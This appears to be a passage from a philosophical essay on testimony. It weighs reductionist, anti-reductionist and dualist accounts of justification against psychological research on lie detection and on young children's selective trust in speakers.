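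Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, describes Sanford Goldberg's example of Polyanna, who thinks the best of everyone and never considers that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. Someone tells her something true, and she has no reason to doubt it, but she would have ignored such a reason if she had had one. By the plain default principle, she is justified in believing what she is told. That seems wrong, and the extra condition, that hearers must monitor what they are told, explains why. Goldberg suggests that hearers meet this condition by unconsciously checking what they hear against what they already believe, and by stopping to think only when the two conflict. Among philosophers who accept a default right to believe what one is told, Herbert says that Graham also requires monitoring and Burge does not.

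Fricker argues that a right combined with constant alertness is no right at all, but this does not quite answer Goldberg and Henderson. She takes the right to be permission not to stay alert, whereas they are making a claim about what justifies the belief. Suppose a driver sees a green light. She would not be justified in believing it is green if her eyes were so bad that it would have looked green whatever its colour, so working eyesight is a condition of her justification. But she doesn't infer that the light is green from the premise that her eyes are working. An anti-reductionist can treat monitoring as the same kind of condition and still hold that the speaker's word is what justifies the hearer. For Fricker, monitoring supplies evidence. The hearer's case for believing the speaker includes the fact that she seemed normal and the knowledge that people who seem normal are usually honest.

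The two accounts disagree about a hearer who monitors well but has no idea how often people who seem honest are honest. Goldberg and Henderson can allow that she is justified, but Fricker cannot, because the absence of warning signs is evidence of honesty only for someone who knows that dishonest people tend to show them. Hardly any adult is like this hearer, though. The nearest real examples are small children, and Fricker has granted them a default right since 1995. She also came to treat part of the dispute as verbal. In *Unreliable Testimony* she mentions Goldberg's claim that a theory with an unconscious filter can still be anti-reductionist, and says that she doesn't wish to debate the label. What matters to her is that the hearer must have an effective filter.

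Herbert objects to the shared requirement itself, that hearers monitor speakers. Philosophers who care about reliability want hearers to monitor because they think monitoring makes hearers' beliefs more likely to be true. But social norms already make most speakers honest, he argues, so a hearer who simply believed everybody would usually be right too. People may in fact monitor all the time, but on his view monitoring isn't what makes their beliefs reliable, just as pulling a face isn't what opens a tight jar.

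Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose that a hearer's monitoring catches half of all false reports and also makes her wrongly reject one true report in ten. She hears 1,000 reports in each of three places:

| True reports out of 1,000 | Share of her beliefs that are true if she believes everything | Share that are true if she monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90% | 94% |
| 700 | 70% | 81% |
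| 500 | 50% | 64% |

In the most honest place the hearer does well whether or not she monitors, and in the least honest she does badly either way, which supports Herbert's claim that monitoring is reliable only where blind trust would be reliable too. Monitoring makes the difference between a good and a bad method only in the middle, and only if the standard for reliability is set between 70% and 81%. With a worse detector the middle band would shrink. Herbert concludes that anyone who thinks monitoring is necessary must defend it on some ground other than reliability. Fricker had such a ground in 1994, since she held that a hearer must be able to defend what she believes, and Polyanna can't. Goldberg has less of a defence, because he values monitoring for making beliefs reliable.

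The monitoring described so far is mostly for signs of lying. Fricker observes that insincerity often shows in a person's manner but an honest mistake seldom does. The man on the train who is wrong about porridge looks and sounds just as he would if he were right, so monitoring him will not help. Fricker handles his case with a separate rule, that on such subjects a hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's competence. An anti-reductionist who adopts only her monitoring requirement has to accept that the woman opposite him is justified in believing him.

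The anti-reductionist could avoid this by treating the topic as a warning sign. If the woman knows that strangers are often wrong about medicine, that knowledge defeats her default right to believe the man until she learns something in his favour. The anti-reductionist then reaches the same verdicts as Fricker about porridge and most other topics on which ordinary people are known to be unreliable. They still disagree about topics on which the hearer has no idea how often people are right. The anti-reductionist lets her believe an apparently honest stranger on such a topic, while Fricker tells her to find out first whether he is in a position to know.

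## What psychology shows about children and lie detection

On Fricker's view, a hearer can defend a belief by saying that the speaker seemed perfectly normal. That defence is good only if liars usually seem different. Fricker thought they do, because few people are expert at lying. Since the 1940s, psychologists have been testing whether she was right. Others have studied how small children choose whom to believe, which bears on whether the reductionist standard is too demanding for them.

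### How well people tell lies from truths

Graham's *Deception detection research* describes the usual experiment. Volunteers, often college students, tell some truths and some lies about their opinions, a film they have just watched or a mock crime. Other people, the judges, then read, hear or watch these statements and mark each as honest or dishonest. They know that some are lies but not how many.

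Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 reports, covering 24,483 judges. They left out studies in which the judges knew the speakers, had special training or used aids such as a polygraph. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, which typically lasted 52 seconds each. Judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61.34% of the truths and 47.55% of the lies. Part of their success with truths came from a general readiness to believe, since they called about 57% of all statements true.

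The results vary little. The best group of judges scored 73% and the worst 31%, but most of the extreme scores came from small groups. Graham notes that police officers and other professionals did about as well as students. He also cites a review of 2,972 judges that found no correlation between confidence and accuracy.

Bond and DePaulo find that people have some ability to detect lies. Compared with how much judges differ from one another, the gap between their 54% accuracy and the 50% expected by chance is larger than most effects that social psychologists study. But this ability is of little use to a hearer. Judges accept 61.34% of truths and 52.45% of lies, so by the odds rule used for Hume's witnesses, a speaker's seeming honest multiplies the odds that he is honest by only 1.17. A hearer who already thought it 90% likely that he was telling the truth should raise that to 91% if he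 seems honest and lower it to 88% if he seems dishonest.

One reason for the poor results is that people look for the wrong signs. Charles Bond and colleagues asked people in 75 countries how they can tell when someone is lying, and Graham reports that 64% answered that liars avert their gaze. But *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) cites a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij, who found no apparent link between lying and either averting the gaze or fidgeting. Liars do tend to speak in a higher voice, give fewer details and move their hands less, but these differences are small, vary from speaker to speaker and are absent from many lies. Honest people who are anxious to be believed also tend to look deceptive. Graham's example is Desdemona, whose fear that Othello would not believe her made her look guilty.

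*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combined results on 66 kinds of behaviour and found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying (a correlation of 0.59). This is awkward for Fricker, who wants hearers to assess sincerity and competence separately. For example, listeners may take a nervous beginner for a liar even when her answer is correct.

### What happens when most statements are honest

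In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups of judges, exactly half the statements were lies. Few people are lied to that often. Suppose instead that 900 of every 1,000 statements a woman hears are honest, and that she judges them by the speakers' demeanour as well as the average judge does. She accepts 552 of the honest statements and rejects 48 of the lies, so she is right about 600 times, whereas she would be right 900 times if she believed everything.

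The figures for other proportions of honest statements are:

| Honest statements | Right if she believes everything | Right if she sorts by demeanour | Share honest among those she accepts by demeanour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| 70% | 70% | 57% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 91% |

When half the statements are lies, as in the laboratory, judging statements by the speaker's demeanour is slightly more accurate than believing everything. Believing everything becomes more accurate once more than about 55% of statements are honest, and at 90% it is ahead by 30 percentage points.

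But most of those 30 points come from honest statements that the woman rejects. If she merely declines to believe them, she misses some truths but acquires no false beliefs. The last column matters more for justification because it shows the reliability of the beliefs she forms. When 90% of statements are honest, 91% of those she accepts are honest, compared with 90% for her friend.

For the extra point, she avoids 48 lies but misses 348 truths. This is worth doing only if one false belief is as bad as missing about seven true ones. If it is as bad as missing eleven, she would do better to believe nobody. So judging by demeanour is the best of the three policies only when the harm of a false belief falls within that narrow range.

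The calculation assumes that she accepts truths and lies at the same rates as judges in a laboratory. Those judges knew that some speakers were lying, so they were probably more suspicious than people usually are. In ordinary conversation a hearer is likely to accept far more of both, which would make the difference between her and her friend even smaller.

Nobody knows how many ordinary statements are honest, and 90% is only an assumption. Michaelian describes the findings of the few studies on how often people lie as mixed. An early study suggested that lying is quite frequent, while in a 1996 study by DePaulo and her colleagues people reported telling one or two lies a day on average. If someone tells two lies a day and makes at least a hundred assertions, at least 98% of them are honest. But other researchers have found that a few people lie often while many rarely do. A hearer's colleagues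 may therefore almost never lie to her while one cousin often does, and an average over all speakers will mislead her about both.

The laboratory studies also concern only lying, so an honest statement in the table may still be mistaken.

### Michaelian and Shieber against monitoring

Michaelian uses these results against Fricker. He accepts that hearers monitor speakers and that lying has some outward signs, but he denies that monitoring achieves much. He cites an earlier study's figures, on which judges accept 78% of truths and 65% of lies. If 90% of speakers are honest, a hearer who monitors this well is right about 91% of the time when she judges a speaker honest. A hearer who trusts everyone is right 90% of the time, and she acquires more true beliefs because she doesn't reject any honest speakers.

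For Michaelian, knowledge requires more than a reliable way of forming beliefs. He thinks it also has to be *sensitive*, meaning that the believer would not have held the belief if it had been false. Suppose a neighbour truthfully tells a woman that the bakery is shut. If she would have believed him just as readily had he been lying, her belief isn't sensitive, however honest her neighbours generally are. Michaelian's argument then runs:

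1. A hearer who trusts blindly would usually have believed the speaker even if he had been lying, so her belief is not sensitive.
2. A hearer who monitors does better only if lies usually show, she looks for the right signs, and she changes her mind when she sees them.
3. The experiments give reason to doubt that these conditions hold.
4. So monitoring does not make her belief sensitive either.

Michaelian concludes that blind trust does not yield knowledge, as Fricker holds, but that she is wrong to think monitoring can provide it. If most people are honest, both hearers are justified in believing what they are told, but neither gains knowledge at the time.

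Many philosophers reject the sensitivity requirement, partly because it seems to rule out too much ordinary knowledge. Michaelian's conclusion about justification does not depend on it. That conclusion needs only the comparison in the last column of the table, which shows a difference of about one point.

In *Against Credibility*, Shieber (2012) also argues that, given the evidence about how people communicate, it is untenable to require hearers to monitor speakers' credibility. This is also a problem for anti-reductionists who require monitoring. In an example from Goldberg that Graham quotes, Ralph makes as many false statements about the New York Yankees as true ones, but when he is wrong he sounds less confident and can't look his listener in the eye. Mary can therefore tell which of his statements to believe, but real speakers seldom give such clear cues.

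### Whether the laboratory is a fair test

In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker replies to Shieber with a comparison. Suppose researchers lead people through a building full of holograms, trick mirrors and trompe l'oeil paintings, and find that they are often wrong about what they see. The finding would be correct for that building, but it would show very little about eyesight elsewhere. Likewise, people who are bad at detecting strangers' lies in a laboratory may be good at detecting lies by the people they usually meet. Fricker also cites one study in which some people spotted liars quite well, and another in which people improved when they learned whether their answers were right.

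Graham thinks this underestimates the research. Bond and DePaulo's collection includes lies told in police interrogations, lies to lovers, and lies by people with a strong motive to succeed. Accuracy still stays within a few points of 50%. Graham also quotes their remark that long-term acquaintances do no better. As for gifted individuals, Michaelian cites a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo suggesting that differences in ability between judges are insignificant.

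This answers the objection that laboratory lies are too tame. Fricker's better objection is that the experiments test only whether people can detect lies from the speaker's behaviour. In ordinary life, a hearer also considers whether this kind of person is usually truthful on this subject, whether he has lied before and, above all, whether he has a motive to lie now. A buyer can doubt a salesman's praise of his car without studying his behaviour, because she knows he wants to sell it. She can also believe him to some degree, while participants in the experiments have to mark each statement true or false.

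Dan Sperber and his colleagues made a broader case for this in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), arguing that people have evolved mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation. Without them, they argued, speakers would exploit listeners until listening no longer benefited them. Hugo Mercier (2017), one of Sperber's co-authors, reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people check what they hear against what they already believe, trust competent and well-meaning sources more, and evaluate arguments critically. This is compatible with people's failure to spot a liar from his face.

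In *The evolution of testimony*, Michaelian rejects Sperber's explanation of why communication is reliable. Like Reid, he attributes this reliability mainly to speakers' honesty rather than to hearers' vigilance. Big Think reports that Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but doubts that this vigilance is directed at telling truth from falsehood. For example, someone may quickly notice an insult or a threat but be poor at noticing a false statement.

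Fricker and Shieber also draw different conclusions from experiments on competence. People more readily believe medical claims from someone who presents himself as a doctor and dresses like one than from a layperson, and they more readily obey a man in a guard's uniform than one in work clothes. Fricker thinks this reflects well on hearers. They can't see competence itself, so they look for things that usually go with it, as a shopper finds marmalade by reading the label on the jar. The strategy works where impostors are rare and medical schools train their students well.

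Hearers can check a speaker's motives and the content of what he says, so Fricker need not conclude that they are helpless, but this does not clearly favour reductionism. Michaelian's blindly trusting hearer ignores only the speaker's manner. She still refuses to believe someone she already has reason to think untrustworthy, such as a speaker with an obvious motive to lie. Reductionists treat these checks as a search for positive reasons, but anti-reductionists can treat them as the discovery of defeaters.

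The lie-detection results do challenge Fricker's account of ordinary honest speakers. Her default of sincerity rests on the claim that nearly all utterances that seem sincere are sincere. This may well be true, but if so, it is mainly because nearly all utterances are sincere. A hearer who notices that her neighbour seems normal learns very little beyond what she already knew about people in general. To justify her belief in what he says, a reductionist must then rely mostly on that general knowledge, which comes closer to the global reductionism that Fricker rejected. Lyons's appeal to folk psychology would suit this hearer better than Fricker's appeal to manner, provided that her folk psychology concerns people's motives rather than cues such as eye contact.

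Fricker also replies that even if experiments showed that hearers screen testimony badly, it would not follow that they don't need to screen it. They might need to screen it better, for example by learning that they cannot pick out liars in certain situations and suspending judgement there. It would be enough for her that people sometimes gain knowledge from testimony. This weakens her earlier position, since in 1994 she accepted that they often do, and treated this as a test that any theory must pass.

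### How people find out about lies

Most lies that come to light do so later. In a 2002 study, Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and their colleagues asked people how they had discovered lies that others had told them. Michaelian reports the results:

| Evidence | Played some part | Sufficient alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information from third parties | 52% | 32% |
| Physical evidence | 31% | 18% |
| The liar's behaviour | 11% | 2% |

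Fewer than 15% of the lies in the study were discovered while the liar was telling them. Michaelian compares the people in the study to detectives, who gather evidence afterwards, rather than to polygraphs.

The paper acknowledges that the study has serious limitations. One is that people can describe only the lies they remember discovering, so successful lies go unreported. A hearer who noticed something odd in a speaker's manner, never believed him and thought no more about it might not remember this as discovering a lie. The figures therefore don't show what proportion of lies people eventually discover.

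Michaelian uses the study to soften his conclusion. A belief may become sensitive some time after the hearer forms it. Suppose a colleague says that he has resigned. That day, the hearer would have believed him even if he had been lying. A month later, if he had lied, she would have seen him at his desk or heard the truth from someone else, and would no longer believe him. By then, Michaelian thinks, her belief can count as knowledge. This happens most often with important matters and with people she will meet again, and seldom when a stranger on holiday tells her something trivial.

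He notes, however, that people often remember a claim but forget where they heard it. They may then keep believing it after learning that its source was dishonest, or come to believe something they first heard from a source they distrusted. Exposing a liar therefore corrects a false belief only if the hearer still connects that belief with the liar.

This account of later discovery helps explain how testimony in a community can be reliable even when hearers are bad at reading faces. It does less to settle whether a hearer is justified in believing a claim when she first hears it. An anti-reductionist may say that she is, because a source whose lies tend to come out is reliable. A reductionist may say that she needs to know that lies on that subject tend to come out. The distinction matters in practice because falsehoods are easier to discover on some subjects than on others. People discover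 a false weather report within a day, but they may never find evidence against a false statement about a private conversation thirty years ago.

### Children choosing between speakers

The adults in these experiments judged strangers with no track record. Young children make some use of a speaker's record when they know it. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris introduced three- and four-year-olds to two speakers who named familiar objects. One named them correctly and the other wrongly, like someone calling a cup a spoon. The speakers then gave conflicting made-up names to objects the children had never seen, and the children had to say what each object was called.

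Children who had consistently identified which speaker was right about the familiar objects then accepted the new names from that speaker, while the other children favoured neither speaker. Koenig and Harris followed this up with three experiments on 119 children, reported in *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005). Four-year-olds preferred information from a speaker who had been accurate over one who had been inaccurate, but three-year-olds did not. Both ages preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who said she didn't.

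In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Pasquini, Corriveau, Koenig and Harris varied how often each speaker was right. Three-year-olds trusted the more accurate speaker only when she had made no mistakes. If she had been right 75% of the time and the other speaker 25%, they showed no clear preference. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker in every comparison. The younger children seem to have lost confidence in anyone who made a single mistake, while the older ones compared how often the speakers were wrong.

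In *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020), Tong, Wang and Danovitch combined many experiments of this kind with children aged three to six. Overall, the children preferred better-informed speakers, four-year-olds more strongly than three-year-olds. They also preferred speakers with attractive social traits. When the better-informed speaker had less attractive traits, children aged four to six still reliably chose her, but three-year-olds did not.

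These children had the kind of evidence that Hume thought hearers need. They already knew what a cup was called, so they could check what each speaker said and use the result to decide whom to believe next. This lets a reductionist credibly say that many four-year-olds have positive reasons for trusting some speakers. It also weakens Reid's claim that children's trust is unlimited until they encounter deceit, since what look like honest mistakes are enough to limit it.

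But choosing the better of two speakers who disagree is easier than doubting a single speaker. Jaswal, Croft, Setia and Cole tested the harder task in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010). An adult hid a sticker in one of two places and told three-year-olds it was in the other. The children went on believing her through repeated trials. When she instead marked the wrong place with an arrow, a different group of three-year-olds soon learned to look in the other place. Three-year-olds thus had much more trouble learning to distrust what a person said than learning to distrust an arrow.

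Three-year-olds appear to believe a lone speaker by default, even against some evidence, and to consider her track record mainly when someone contradicts her. This fits the anti-reductionist picture of how people start out. But the default persists after the children have a reason to doubt the adult, so neither principle justifies them in believing her for the fifth time.

### The objection from young children

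The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual form of the objection. If hearers need reasons independent of testimony to think a speaker reliable, then a three-year-old needs such reasons before she can be justified in believing her parents. She hasn't lived long enough to confirm many of their reports. But it is absurd to say that she isn't justified in believing her father when he says the stove is hot or her grandmother is coming on Sunday. So hearers don't need such reasons.

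The experiments weaken one step of this argument. If a few minutes with two strangers can give a four-year-old grounds to prefer one of them, a few years with her parents may give her a good deal of evidence about how reliable they are, since, as Shogenji noted, parents often name things while the child can see them. She has less evidence of their reliability about germs or distant countries, and a child of eighteen months has little on any subject. The objection therefore still applies to the youngest children, and to claims that no small child can check.

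Jennifer Lackey, whose own theory takes something from each side, replied differently in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection* (2005). She argued that the objection is no better for anti-reductionists than for reductionists, because anti-reductionists also set a condition on hearers, namely that they have no undefeated defeater. In outline, her argument is:

1. Very young children cannot have reasons for trusting a speaker only if they lack the ability to appreciate such reasons.
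2. A child who cannot appreciate that a speaker is reliable cannot appreciate that he is unreliable either.
3. So she cannot have, or respond to, the defeaters that anti-reductionists say would cancel her justification.
4. If the condition about defeaters requires this ability, she fails it, and anti-reductionists must also say that she isn't justified.
5. If it doesn't, she meets it whatever happens, because nothing could count as a defeater for her.

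Suppose a toddler's older brother tells her every day that there is a tiger in the cupboard, and she finds no tiger each time she looks. An adult who kept believing him would have an overwhelming defeater. If the toddler can't connect the empty cupboard with her brother's reliability, she has no defeater, and the default principle implies that she is still justified in believing him on the hundredth day. An anti-reductionist could say that children need not meet the no-defeater condition until they are old enough to understand it. But a reductionist can say the same about the need for positive reasons, as Fricker does.

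Anti-reductionists can fairly answer the claim that a condition met trivially is worthless by comparing testimony with perception. A toddler who sees a dog seems justified in believing that it is there, although she could not understand a warning about trick mirrors. If testimony is also a basic source of justification, her inability to grasp defeaters need not matter there either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a related argument against placing demands on hearers, which is that such demands over-intellectualise belief.

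This answer relies on the parallel between testimony and perception, which reductionists deny, so it cannot persuade them. It does show that the two conditions are not quite equally demanding, since a child can lack defeaters without any mental effort but can have positive reasons only if she has gathered them. Lackey's reply seems to me to succeed against the claim that the case of young children refutes reductionism by itself. But an anti-reductionist who already has other grounds for a default entitlement can still apply that entitlement to children.

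The experiments also bear on Lackey's second step, that the ability to appreciate reliability comes with the ability to appreciate unreliability. The three-year-olds who lost confidence in a speaker after one mistake, but could not weigh 75% accuracy against 25%, seem to notice unreliability before they can use degrees of reliability. If so, there may be a period in which a child can have a simple defeater but has little grasp of positive reasons, and the default principle would suit her better than the reductionist one. But in the sticker experiment, children of about the same age kept looking where the adult said the sticker was, even after meeting the defeater several times. The evidence does not yet show a clear age at which a child can meet either condition.

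## Lackey's dualism and other hybrid accounts

Jennifer Lackey argued that young children are as much of a problem for anti-reductionists as for reductionists. She thinks both sides are also wrong about adults, because each focuses on one of the two people in the conversation. Reductionists require the hearer to have good reasons, but ignore whether the speaker is in fact a good source. Anti-reductionists place nearly all the requirements on the speaker, and require only that the hearer have no reason for doubt. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2006) and her book *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey proposed dualism, which places requirements on both people. She supports it with two stories, one against each side.

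### Good reasons for trusting a bad source

The story against reductionism is called "Nested Speaker", and Lackey went through it in an interview with Richard Marshall. With the names that Faulkner (2009) gives in his review of *Learning from Words*, it runs as follows:

1. Fred has excellent reasons to think that Helen is a reliable source on a wide range of subjects.
2. Helen tells him that Pauline is highly trustworthy, especially about wild birds. For once Helen is wrong. Pauline is insincere and incompetent, and worst of all about birds.
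3. Pauline tells Fred that the albatross has a larger wingspan than any other wild bird, including the condor.
4. This is true, but Pauline believes it only through wishful thinking.
5. Fred has no reason to doubt her, and believes what she says.

If Fred trusts Pauline on Helen's word, and knows from his own experience that Helen is reliable, he meets even the strict reductionist requirement. So reductionists must say that his belief is justified. Lackey says that it clearly isn't, because Pauline's report is unreliable, however good his reasons for trusting it.

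Lackey also gives a similar case without a go-between. Max has known Ethel for ten years and has excellent grounds for thinking her reliable. During a personal crisis that nobody knows about, she tells him that someone has stolen her purse, although she has no reason to think so. By coincidence, someone had stolen it in a coffee shop earlier that day.

Fred and Max are right by luck, so their beliefs are not knowledge, but the beliefs may still be justified. Suppose a cook has checked her oven thermometer every week for years, and this morning it stuck at what happens to be the right temperature. Most people would say she is justified in believing the reading but doesn't know it is correct. If Fred is like the cook, the positive-reasons requirement gives the right answer about him, because it is a requirement for justification. A reductionist can add whatever else knowledge requires.

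Faulkner similarly objects that Lackey burdens reductionists with internalism, the view that a belief's justification depends only on things within the believer's own grasp. Reductionists need not accept this. They can distinguish a weak sense of justification, in which Fred's trust in Pauline is reasonable, from a strong one, in which reasons justify a belief only if they actually lead to reliable testimony. They can then agree with Lackey that Fred lacks strong justification. Faulkner says the resulting theory is Lackey's dualism, so he classes her as a sophisticated reductionist.

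Lackey denies this, arguing that the speaker's reliability can't be reduced to the hearer's perception, memory and inference. She concludes that part of the hearer's justification is distinctive to testimony. But the accuracy of a cook's thermometer can't be reduced to the cook's perception, memory or inference either, and nobody concludes that thermometers are a basic source of justification. Lackey's point seems to hold for every instrument people rely on, so it doesn't show that testimony is special.

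### The alien's diary

In the story against anti-reductionism, Sam, an average human, is walking in a forest when he sees someone drop a book. He can tell from her appearance that she is an alien, but he knows nothing about her kind or her planet. He picks up the book, which seems to be a diary in English. He reads the first page and comes to believe that tigers ate some of the aliens while they were exploring Earth.

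Lackey stipulates that the diary is what it seems to be, and that the entry is true and reliably written. Sam has no reason to think that these aliens lie. If having no defeater were enough, he would be justified in believing the entry.

Lackey thinks it would be plainly irrational for Sam to believe what the diary appears to say. The aliens may routinely deceive others. Their language may be "Twenglish", which looks exactly like English but uses the sign for "not" to affirm things. The apparent diary may be science fiction. She says that, for all Sam knows, each of these is as likely as an honest diary in English. Taken literally, this would make the probability of an honest diary at most 25%, and he should suspend judgement.

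The probabilities need not be equal. An alien who writes fluent English has probably learned it from English speakers, and would then use "not" as they do. But this helps Lackey, because it is a positive reason for trusting the diary. Any explanation of why Sam might reasonably believe the entry gives him some evidence about its author.

Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2014), replies that Sam does have a defeater. Sam believes he is dealing with a radically new kind of source, and he has no evidence of how aliens use testimony. He also has an adult's long experience of how testimony goes wrong. That experience lets him dismiss the idea that a human author is writing in something that only looks like English, but he can't dismiss it for an alien author, so he ought to doubt whether the diary is reliable. By Lackey's own definition, a doubt that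 someone ought to have can be a normative defeater. An anti-reductionist can therefore agree that Sam does not know about the tigers.

Lackey might object that nothing in Sam's evidence shows that the diary is unreliable. Perrine grants this but points out that a person can be obliged to doubt a source without being obliged to think it is unreliable.

A more serious objection, familiar from the unsigned record of Orrin Vale's sheep, is that anyone who treats ignorance of a source as a defeater has given up the default view. Perrine answers that ignorance alone is not a defeater. It becomes one only in a hearer who recognises that the source is new to him and who also knows how testimony can fail. He changes the story to remove each of these features in turn:

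- Sam finds the book with no alien in sight, and takes the author to be human. Perrine says that he knows what he reads.
- Sam is four years old, and thinks he has seen an alien like the ones on television. He reads the entry and believes it. Perrine says that he knows too, because he has never learned how testimony goes wrong and so has no such possibilities to rule out.

Only the case of the four-year-old separates the rival views. The story without the alien does not, because an adult has plenty of evidence about human diaries, so a reductionist can also say that Sam knows. If Perrine is right about the four-year-old, a child can learn about the tigers from a page that does not give his father knowledge, and he may lose such knowledge as he grows up by discovering that people lie. The visitor to the widget factory also lost a justified belief by learning something true, so this is less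 absurd than it sounds. But anyone who already thinks that small children need reasons will not accept Perrine's verdict on the boy, so the story is unlikely to change many minds.

His reply shows that an anti-reductionist can deny that Sam knows, but in making it he concedes a good deal to Lackey. Normal adults all know how testimony can fail, so on Perrine's account any adult who has no evidence about a source and recognises that it is radically new to her has a defeater. Perrine and Lackey therefore agree that no adult in Sam's position should believe the diary, but they disagree about why.

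Perrine also reports smaller complaints about the story. One is that diaries contain much besides factual reports, so finding a diary is not a reason to believe every line of it. Another comes from Martin Kusch, who doubts that Sam is entitled to regard the alien as a person who can testify. If Kusch is right, the story does not test anti-reductionism. Perrine thinks Lackey could easily repair such faults, for instance by replacing the diary with a captain's log.

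The story does not count against the more modest default view suggested by Reid and Graham, on which an unknown source gives a hearer some reason to believe but often not enough. Perrine calls Lackey's target "strong" non-reductionism, the view that what testimony contributes by itself is enough for knowledge. He counts Lackey as a weaker kind of non-reductionist because she thinks testimony contributes something of its own. Faulkner uses a different test and calls her a reductionist because she does not think that testimony passes on the speaker's knowledge.

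### The conditions

Lackey's full list of conditions is longer than the two stories suggest. Palermos (2011), in *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition*, reproduces it from her book. A hearer knows something, or is justified in believing it, on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if:

1. she believes it on the basis of the content of the testimony;
2. the testimony is reliable, or otherwise conducive to truth;
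3. she is a reliable or properly functioning recipient of testimony;
4. she receives the testimony in an environment suitable for receiving reliable testimony;
5. she has no undefeated defeater, whether a doubt she has or one she ought to have;
6. she has appropriate positive reasons for accepting the testimony.

The view mainly requires that the testimony be reliable and that the hearer have positive reasons and no undefeated defeater. The other conditions rule out particular ways of going wrong. An example in *Testimonial knowledge* explains the condition about content. A woman sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice, and a listener believes it purely because of how her voice sounds. Her testimony caused his belief, but he is relying on the sound and not on what she said.

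The condition that the hearer function properly excludes people like Quinn, from an example of Lackey's described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn has no reason to doubt it, but he would have believed it even with massive evidence that Kevin was joking.

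Lackey adds the condition about the environment because of a case in which a traveller asks the way in a city where all but one of the residents deceive outsiders, and happens to ask the reliable one. She is like Henry, who happened to look at one of the few real barns. As with Henry, it is easier to agree that she doesn't know the way than that she isn't justified in believing what she was told.

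### How little the hearer needs

Reductionists want the hearer's reasons to justify the belief by themselves. Lackey wants them only to make it "rational, or at least, not irrational" for the hearer to accept what she is told, because the speaker's reliability contributes the rest. She describes three sorts of reason that people pick up from ordinary experience:

- Reasons about contexts. People learn to be less critical of an astronomy lecture than of an astrology lecture.
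- Reasons about kinds of report. A speaker is likely to be right about the time or her own name, and less likely to be right about politics, UFOs or the achievements of her children.
- Reasons about kinds of speaker. Accountants tend to be reliable about taxes, while politicians in the middle of a campaign tend to be unreliable about their opponents.

A hearer can have positive reasons to believe a speaker she has never met. A traveller asking the way to her hotel has such a reason if she picks a local, so dualism can easily account for testimony from strangers like this.

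Nearly every adult has some reason of this sort in nearly every conversation, so the condition may be redundant. Palermos calls having positive reasons and having no defeaters two sides of the same coin, since both require the hearer to stay alert. He notes that, by Lackey's own account, defeaters better explain one of her examples, which contrasts a calm witness to a robbery with a confused one who smells of alcohol. If a hearer who functions properly and notices nothing wrong almost always has a positive reason too, the sixth condition excludes hardly anyone but Sam.

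A condition can matter even if people nearly always meet it, just as fires need oxygen although it is almost everywhere. If Lackey is right, hearers may trust a stranger about the way to the station because of what they know about strangers and stations, and they have no general right to trust without such knowledge. She therefore disagrees with anti-reductionists about why trust is justified, although the two views seldom lead to different verdicts on actual hearers.

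It is harder to say what the condition requires in doubtful cases. In the earlier example, a man on a train says that porridge lowers blood pressure. The woman opposite knows that people rarely invent such claims but often misremember them. Fricker's rule requires her to know something about the man's competence before she believes him. Dualism gives no definite answer until someone specifies how weak a reason can be and still make belief "not irrational".

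Suppose that the woman's reasons make it 60% likely that the man is right. If he is a cardiologist on holiday, his statement is reliable, but she doesn't know that he is a cardiologist, so his reliability can't make her confidence any more rational, and outright belief seems to go beyond her evidence. If Lackey says that believing him is still not irrational, she seems to grant a small default entitlement to make up the difference. If the woman's reasons instead make it 95% likely that he is right, she has about as much as a local reductionist would ask for, and his actual reliability isn't needed to make her belief rational.

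Lackey could reply that outright belief does not require any fixed probability, or that ordinary knowledge of people usually supports a probability well above 60%. The second reply is plausible for names, breakfasts and directions, but on those subjects Fricker's defaults already let hearers believe what they are told. Lackey's weaker requirement would make a difference on subjects like medicine, where it is least obvious that weak reasons should be enough.

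The speaker condition has another odd consequence. Two women on different trains might hear the same remark about porridge from men who look and sound alike, one a cardiologist and the other repeating a half-remembered magazine article. The women have the same evidence. Lackey must say that, if this evidence meets her minimum, only the woman who heard the cardiologist is justified, although neither woman can tell which man she heard. Whether this is acceptable depends, as it did with Burge's brain in a vat, on whether justification has to connect people's beliefs to the facts.

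### Whether the hearer deserves credit

Palermos is sympathetic to dualism but thinks it conflicts with an argument Lackey made in 2007 against virtue reliabilism, the view that a person knows something only if she believes the truth mainly because of her own reliable abilities. In her example, a traveller gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person he meets for directions, and that person knows the area and answers correctly. The traveller now knows the way, but Lackey said that his being right has almost nothing to do with him and almost everything to do with his informant.

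Virtue reliabilists give credit this role because of cases like Temp's, which Palermos takes from Duncan Pritchard. Temp's job is to record the temperature of a room. His broken thermometer fluctuates randomly, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp is always right, yet he doesn't know the temperature, because his abilities do nothing to make his beliefs true.

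Palermos argues that the traveller is not at all like Temp, because a normal traveller would not ask an obvious tourist and would be wary of someone shifty or evasive. If a villager told him to turn left at the city hall, he would realise something was wrong. Lackey's own conditions require such responsiveness, so by her account he deserves a significant share of the credit, though less than his informant does. This meets the weaker requirement that Pritchard proposed in place of virtue reliabilism, that a person's success in believing the truth be creditable "to a significant degree" to her own cognitive agency.

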